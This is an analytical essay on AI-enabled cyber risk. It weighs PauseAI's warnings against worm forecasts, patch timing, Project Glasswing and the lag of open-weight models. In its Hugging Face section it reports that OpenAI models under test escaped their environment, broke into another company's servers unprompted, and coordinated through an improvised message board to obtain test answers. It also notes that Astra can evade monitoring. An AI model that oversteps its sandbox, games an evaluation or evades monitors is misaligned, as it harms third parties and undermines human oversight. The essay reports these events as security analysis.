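Attackers have also used AI agents against infrastructure. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The next month, The Hacker News reported an FBI warning about automated attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure worldwide (*FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). In a break-in at an internet provider,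 attackers reached subscriber records and planted code for remote access on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked that attack to a tool called CyberStrikeAI (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

Such tools are hard to withdraw. Researchers found 8,427 control panels for ARTEX, an AI hacking program, exposed on the internet. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the program was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Some may belong to security researchers, but the removal did not stop people from installing ARTEX.

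### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had broken into its systems and spread through them over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and it informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible.

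OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their safeguards reduced to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to attack it. By Epoch AI's count, they used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

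The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a few accounts on other services. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents broke into part of OpenAI's cloud. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

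Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the public models, which its users download and run on their own computers. Such tampering could have made the attack much worse. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

PauseAI's second condition was that bad actors get hold of the model, but no criminal had to obtain this one. Its weights had not been leaked or published, and the people running it were trying to measure how dangerous it was. The incident was closer to the misaligned AI that PauseAI mentions but leaves out of its conditions. It also weakens the reassurance PauseAI took from the fact that Mythos was kept from the public. The harm happened during a test, although extensive testing before release is one of the remedies the page proposes.

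In their article, Meindertsma and Barten had imagined an AI that hacks for its own ends. The break-in is some evidence for that, since the models chose a victim nobody had given them. But OpenAI had asked them to hack, and they did it to get the answers to a test, not money or computing power. Their training may have contributed. Axios reports that one training run sometimes rewarded OpenAI's models for exploiting their surroundings when their normal tools didn't work. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

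OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call let it continue. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI. The commercial models it first tried to use for the investigation refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

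Some people who build these models now give similar warnings to Meindertsma's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in November 2026 that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

### How likely is a catastrophic worm?

None of these attacks resembled PauseAI's worst case, a virus that uses many zero-days to infect almost any computer. The most careful estimate of a similar danger is in Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a report for GovAI. It covers worms that destroy, corrupt or encrypt data on large numbers of machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead was one of the sceptics in Transformer's article.

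Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to making such a worm is what they call an *elite exploit*, which has to work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive remote control of a machine, and spread without anybody clicking on anything. The events of 2017 support this. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months others had used them in both worms, so the rest of the work was evidently much easier. Many people would also be willing to try. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made it too difficult.

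The quality of the exploits therefore matters more than their number, since thousands of minor flaws would not make a worm. A few elite exploits for Windows were enough to do $10 billion of damage. They were no longer zero-days, because Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it. PauseAI's universal virus would be much harder to make than a worm that does enormous damage.

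Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, about two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, anyone could download an AI model without safeguards that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work.

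| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, if AI stopped improving | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance, if AI helped with elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, if AI stopped improving | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage, if AI helped with elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

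Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and the damage estimates look too high. Major worms caused about $1 billion of damage a year on average between 2009 and 2025, so Halstead and Righetti find the figures for the first scenario implausible. Using their own model, they estimate the additional damage from AI at about $1–10 billion a year. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the level of risk, but both groups thought that AI of this kind would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm.

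Even a very bad worm might fall well short of the "civilisational catastrophe" PauseAI warned of. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Without those limits, Halstead and Righetti estimate, such worms could have done about $100 billion of damage, or roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. This estimate counts only economic losses, but a worm that shut down hospitals or power grids could also kill people.

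The median expert expected AI to provide this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They think an openly available version of Mythos without safeguards might already provide that much help, but nobody had released such a model when they wrote.

No AI-driven attack on the scale Meindertsma feared is publicly known to have happened by early December 2026. Bored Panda's *AI Agent Swarms Are Hacking "Half The Internet" In "Black October" Phenomenon* claims far more, but this is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with the five attacks Switzerland had counted by November. Some attacks will have gone unnoticed, especially those by spies, but a worm that disabled computers across whole countries would be hard to miss. The absence of such a worm doesn't refute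 the forecasts of 41% and 15%, because they assumed that anyone could download a model able to help make one.

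## Whether defenders can patch in time, and whether to stop training

WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits for flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. PauseAI expects AI to make slow patching far more dangerous because, according to its page on cyber risk, patching takes longer than attacking, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw while defenders need to find them all. Later evidence strongly supports the claim that patching takes longer, but whether defenders need to find every flaw depends on how the software is designed.

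### How long machines stay open

Once exploits are quick to write, how long machines stay exposed depends almost entirely on how fast people patch. In a hypothetical example, an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs one day to write an exploit, and the defender needs three weeks to write a fix and install it on every machine, so the machines are open to attack for about 20 days. If a better AI cuts the attacker's work from a day to an hour, that window grows by less than a day. If the attacker still needs a day but the defender finishes in one week, the window shrinks to six days.

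Now suppose defenders get the AI 12 weeks before attackers do. If they find a flaw in the first nine weeks, they can close it before the attackers start looking. A flaw they find at the end of week 11 stays open until the end of week 14, which gives attackers about 13 days to use it. A machine that nobody updates stays vulnerable no matter how long the head start is.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) puts the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos at two weeks, which matches Meindertsma's estimate. That seems to be the time maintainers need to produce a fix, and system owners still have to install it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), companies often test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require downtime.

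Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows them where the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take rare expertise, which gave owners some time to install the fix. When Anthropic gave Mythos 18 recent Firefox patches, it built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. Axios reported that the slowest of those took less than six hours.

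Freely available models can now do some of this too. Firefox's developers publish code fixes before users get the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Real attackers are about as quick. Digital Today reports attacks on two programming tools soon after their flaws became public, within 20 hours for Langflow and 10 hours for Marimo, though those attackers may not have used AI.

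PauseAI's other reason is that fixing a program's flaws achieves little until only a few remain. Suppose a program still has 20 flaws, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If defenders fix all but two, it falls to 19%.

But many attacks need more than one flaw. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process, so attackers try to combine a flaw that lets them run code with another that lets them escape the sandbox, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. If each of those two layers has two flaws left, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw in each is under 4%. PauseAI's point applies best to the many old or simple systems with a single layer of protection.

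### Four remedies and Greenberg's objection

PauseAI lists four remedies:

- Do not let anyone train a model that can find zero-days.
- Test models extensively before releasing them, and keep the dangerous ones private.
- Impose strict security rules on AI companies so that nobody can leak the weights.
- Require companies to use such a model to find flaws, report them to the software's maintainers and allow enough time for patching before release.

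PauseAI prefers the ban on training, which it calls the safest path, but it also says that patching before release could "dramatically improve cybersecurity everywhere" if companies do it properly.

Meindertsma expected tests to miss some abilities, and he told Clearer Thinking that they also come too late. He welcomed the pre-release testing that President Biden's executive order required, but the company has already built the model by the time it is tested, and something can go wrong inside the lab. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, bears out that worry.

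Greenberg objected to the alternative. If an AI can debug code at all, he asked, what would stop someone from using it on code they didn't write, and how could the AI tell? The only solution he saw was to forbid AI from debugging code. Meindertsma called this a very good point and said he was not convinced that anyone could build a "provably safe" system.

Greenberg then pointed out that even a flashlight isn't provably safe, since you can hit someone over the head with it. Meindertsma did not know how strict the standard should be, and hoped that mathematicians and safety researchers could write it. He answered the complaint that this was vague by saying that people can undo a pause but not the creation of superhuman AI. That is a fair reason to accept a vague standard for a while, but it doesn't explain how a coding model could ever meet it.

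Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has since run something close to an experiment on Greenberg's question. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026, to make the model less useful to criminals. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws:

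| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

Without Moonshot's intervention, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor. The intervention reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. Moonshot may have missed some material, but most of the gain probably came from general training in coding and reasoning, as it did with Mythos.

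This result strongly supports Greenberg. A ban on models that can find zero-days would in practice ban models that are very good at programming, a drawback that PauseAI doesn't mention. The result is just as much a problem for anyone who hopes companies can publish strong coding models that can't hack.

### Project Glasswing

The main real-world test of patching before release began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations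 in more than 15 countries in June, including some in power, water and healthcare.

Firefox is the best example of successful patching. In a single release, Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla says just one such flaw would have been an emergency in 2025, and warns that other teams may have to put everything else aside to keep up. Mozilla has paid staff for this work and Firefox normally updates itself, but most of the software PauseAI worries about has neither advantage.

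The results for open-source software were much less encouraging. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

That figure makes the project look worse than it was. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many of those periods had just begun. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But others asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Businesses repairing their own code did better, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. Finding flaws was no longer the hard part for either group, but the volunteer maintainers lacked people to check the reports and write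 the fixes.

PauseAI called Glasswing "damage control for a crisis they manufactured". It objected that a private company had decided to build such a system without any democratic say, and was now asking the public to trust it with the solution. It said organisations without early access could only hope for the best. PauseAI also doubted that Anthropic could keep the model safe, since the company had accidentally published part of Claude Code's source code a few weeks earlier. Its best practical objection was that many embedded devices, industrial control systems and other old machines may never get a patch at all, so the 12-week head start in the invented example would not help them.

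A reader replied under the article that OpenAI and others would have built the same capability a few months later, so it was responsible for Anthropic to build it first and give it only to defenders. OpenAI took even less time than that. Its GPT-5.5 came out in April, the same month as Mythos, and the British AI Security Institute counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. The reader's argument is a good defence of how Anthropic released the model, but a weaker one of building it, because every company in a race can say the same about its rivals. PauseAI wants governments to stop all the companies at once.

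### How long the head start lasts

Defenders have time to patch until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without protection against misuse.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute measured the delay by comparing open-weight models with older private ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as private models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026.

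Counting four to seven months from April gives August to November 2026. The institute cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made, so the actual date could be later. Moonshot's Kimi K3 remained well behind the American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a longer lag on private tests than on public ones, so public test scores probably overstate how close the open models are.

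GLM 5.3 has narrowed the gap. According to a September 2026 post on the programming blog jyn.dev, it leads a public test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting them, it scored 54.4%, against 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller version runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000, and another group has published a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. These facts suggest that the head start was already running out in September, though they don't prove that an open-weight model can find zero-days as well as Mythos could in April.

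Meanwhile, OpenAI decided it could sell a model with these abilities to the public. The company's safety policy calls a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In tests, it had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but at first only selected testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

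PauseAI's remedy would have kept Astra private. OpenAI relied on safeguards instead. In a test of known tricks for getting hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are supposed to catch what the model lets through, but a criminal can try many times. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also concedes that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitoring when researchers tell it to. As recently as May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Still, OpenAI can cut off a criminal's access to Astra, and he can't permanently remove its safeguards as he could with a downloaded model.

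### Whether defence can catch up

Mozilla thinks that defenders can now win "decisively". Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find and fix them all, because the number of flaws is finite. Mozilla reports that Mythos found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover entirely new kinds. However, it worries that AI might write code too complicated for people to understand.

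The security specialist Eric Rescorla is less hopeful. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), a draft dated 26 July, he concludes that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Attackers have similar tools to defenders, so they will often find the same flaws before defenders can get patches installed. He accepts that Mozilla may eventually be right that the supply of flaws will run out, but says Firefox is a poor example because Mozilla had early access to Mythos.

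Mozilla and Rescorla disagree less than it seems. Maintainers already receive reports of the same flaw from several researchers using AI, which Rescorla cites as a sign that attackers will find it too. But if similar models find similar flaws, defenders who search first will fix the flaws that attackers would have found. The overlap hurts defenders when both sides start searching at the same time. Firefox shows how early access can help a well-staffed project, while Rescorla describes the situation other projects face.

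Instead of racing to find flaws one at a time, defenders can prove that code is free of certain flaws. A programmer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and writes a mathematical proof that it holds for every permitted input. A computer then checks each step. According to the post on jyn.dev, language models are good at writing Lean, a language people use for such proofs.

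Such proofs would address PauseAI's point that defenders must find every flaw, because a single proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. But they cover only the properties that somebody chose to state. They resemble Meindertsma's "provably safe" standard, but they apply to ordinary software, not to the AI that writes the proofs. Rescorla thinks AI could similarly help by rewriting old programs in safer languages. He warns that engineers can't easily review so much new code, and suggests formal proofs as one way to check it.

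Better code helps only the machines that run it. The post on jyn.dev therefore argues that governments should pay for fixes and set deadlines for them, especially at hospitals and local governments. Rescorla also wants public money for critical systems and widely used open-source software. PauseAI's four remedies all target AI companies, and none would help hospitals install finished patches faster.

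### What a halt would do now

A halt to training would come too late to keep AI from finding zero-days, since Meindertsma would leave existing models legal and nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded. It could still lengthen defenders' head start, because the best models are private. If everyone stopped training, defenders would still have the better tools and could keep patching for as long as the halt lasted.

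Considering only hacking, a worldwide halt to training would probably help defenders, but it would have to include China. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers might catch up within months and publish the weights. Attackers and defenders would then have equally good models, which is when slow patching does the most harm, so a purely American halt would probably hurt defenders.

Greenberg had raised a similar worry, that the least responsible developers would carry on. Meindertsma agreed this was a risk, but told Clearer Thinking that governments could track the necessary chips, because nearly all of them come from one Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on machines from one Dutch company. Export controls already use this bottleneck, with mixed results. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which, if true, would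 mean companies can get around the current controls. PauseAI wants an international treaty, which might work better because China would have agreed to enforce it.

Halting training would not stop attackers from becoming more capable either. Rescorla expects people to keep discovering new uses for existing models even if nobody improves them, and thinks the technology is too valuable to abandon. If new tools can make a finished model more dangerous, as Meindertsma argues when discussing tests, they can do so during a pause.

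After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security, according to the company, and held back one large training run until 28 August. It released Astra six days after restarting that run.
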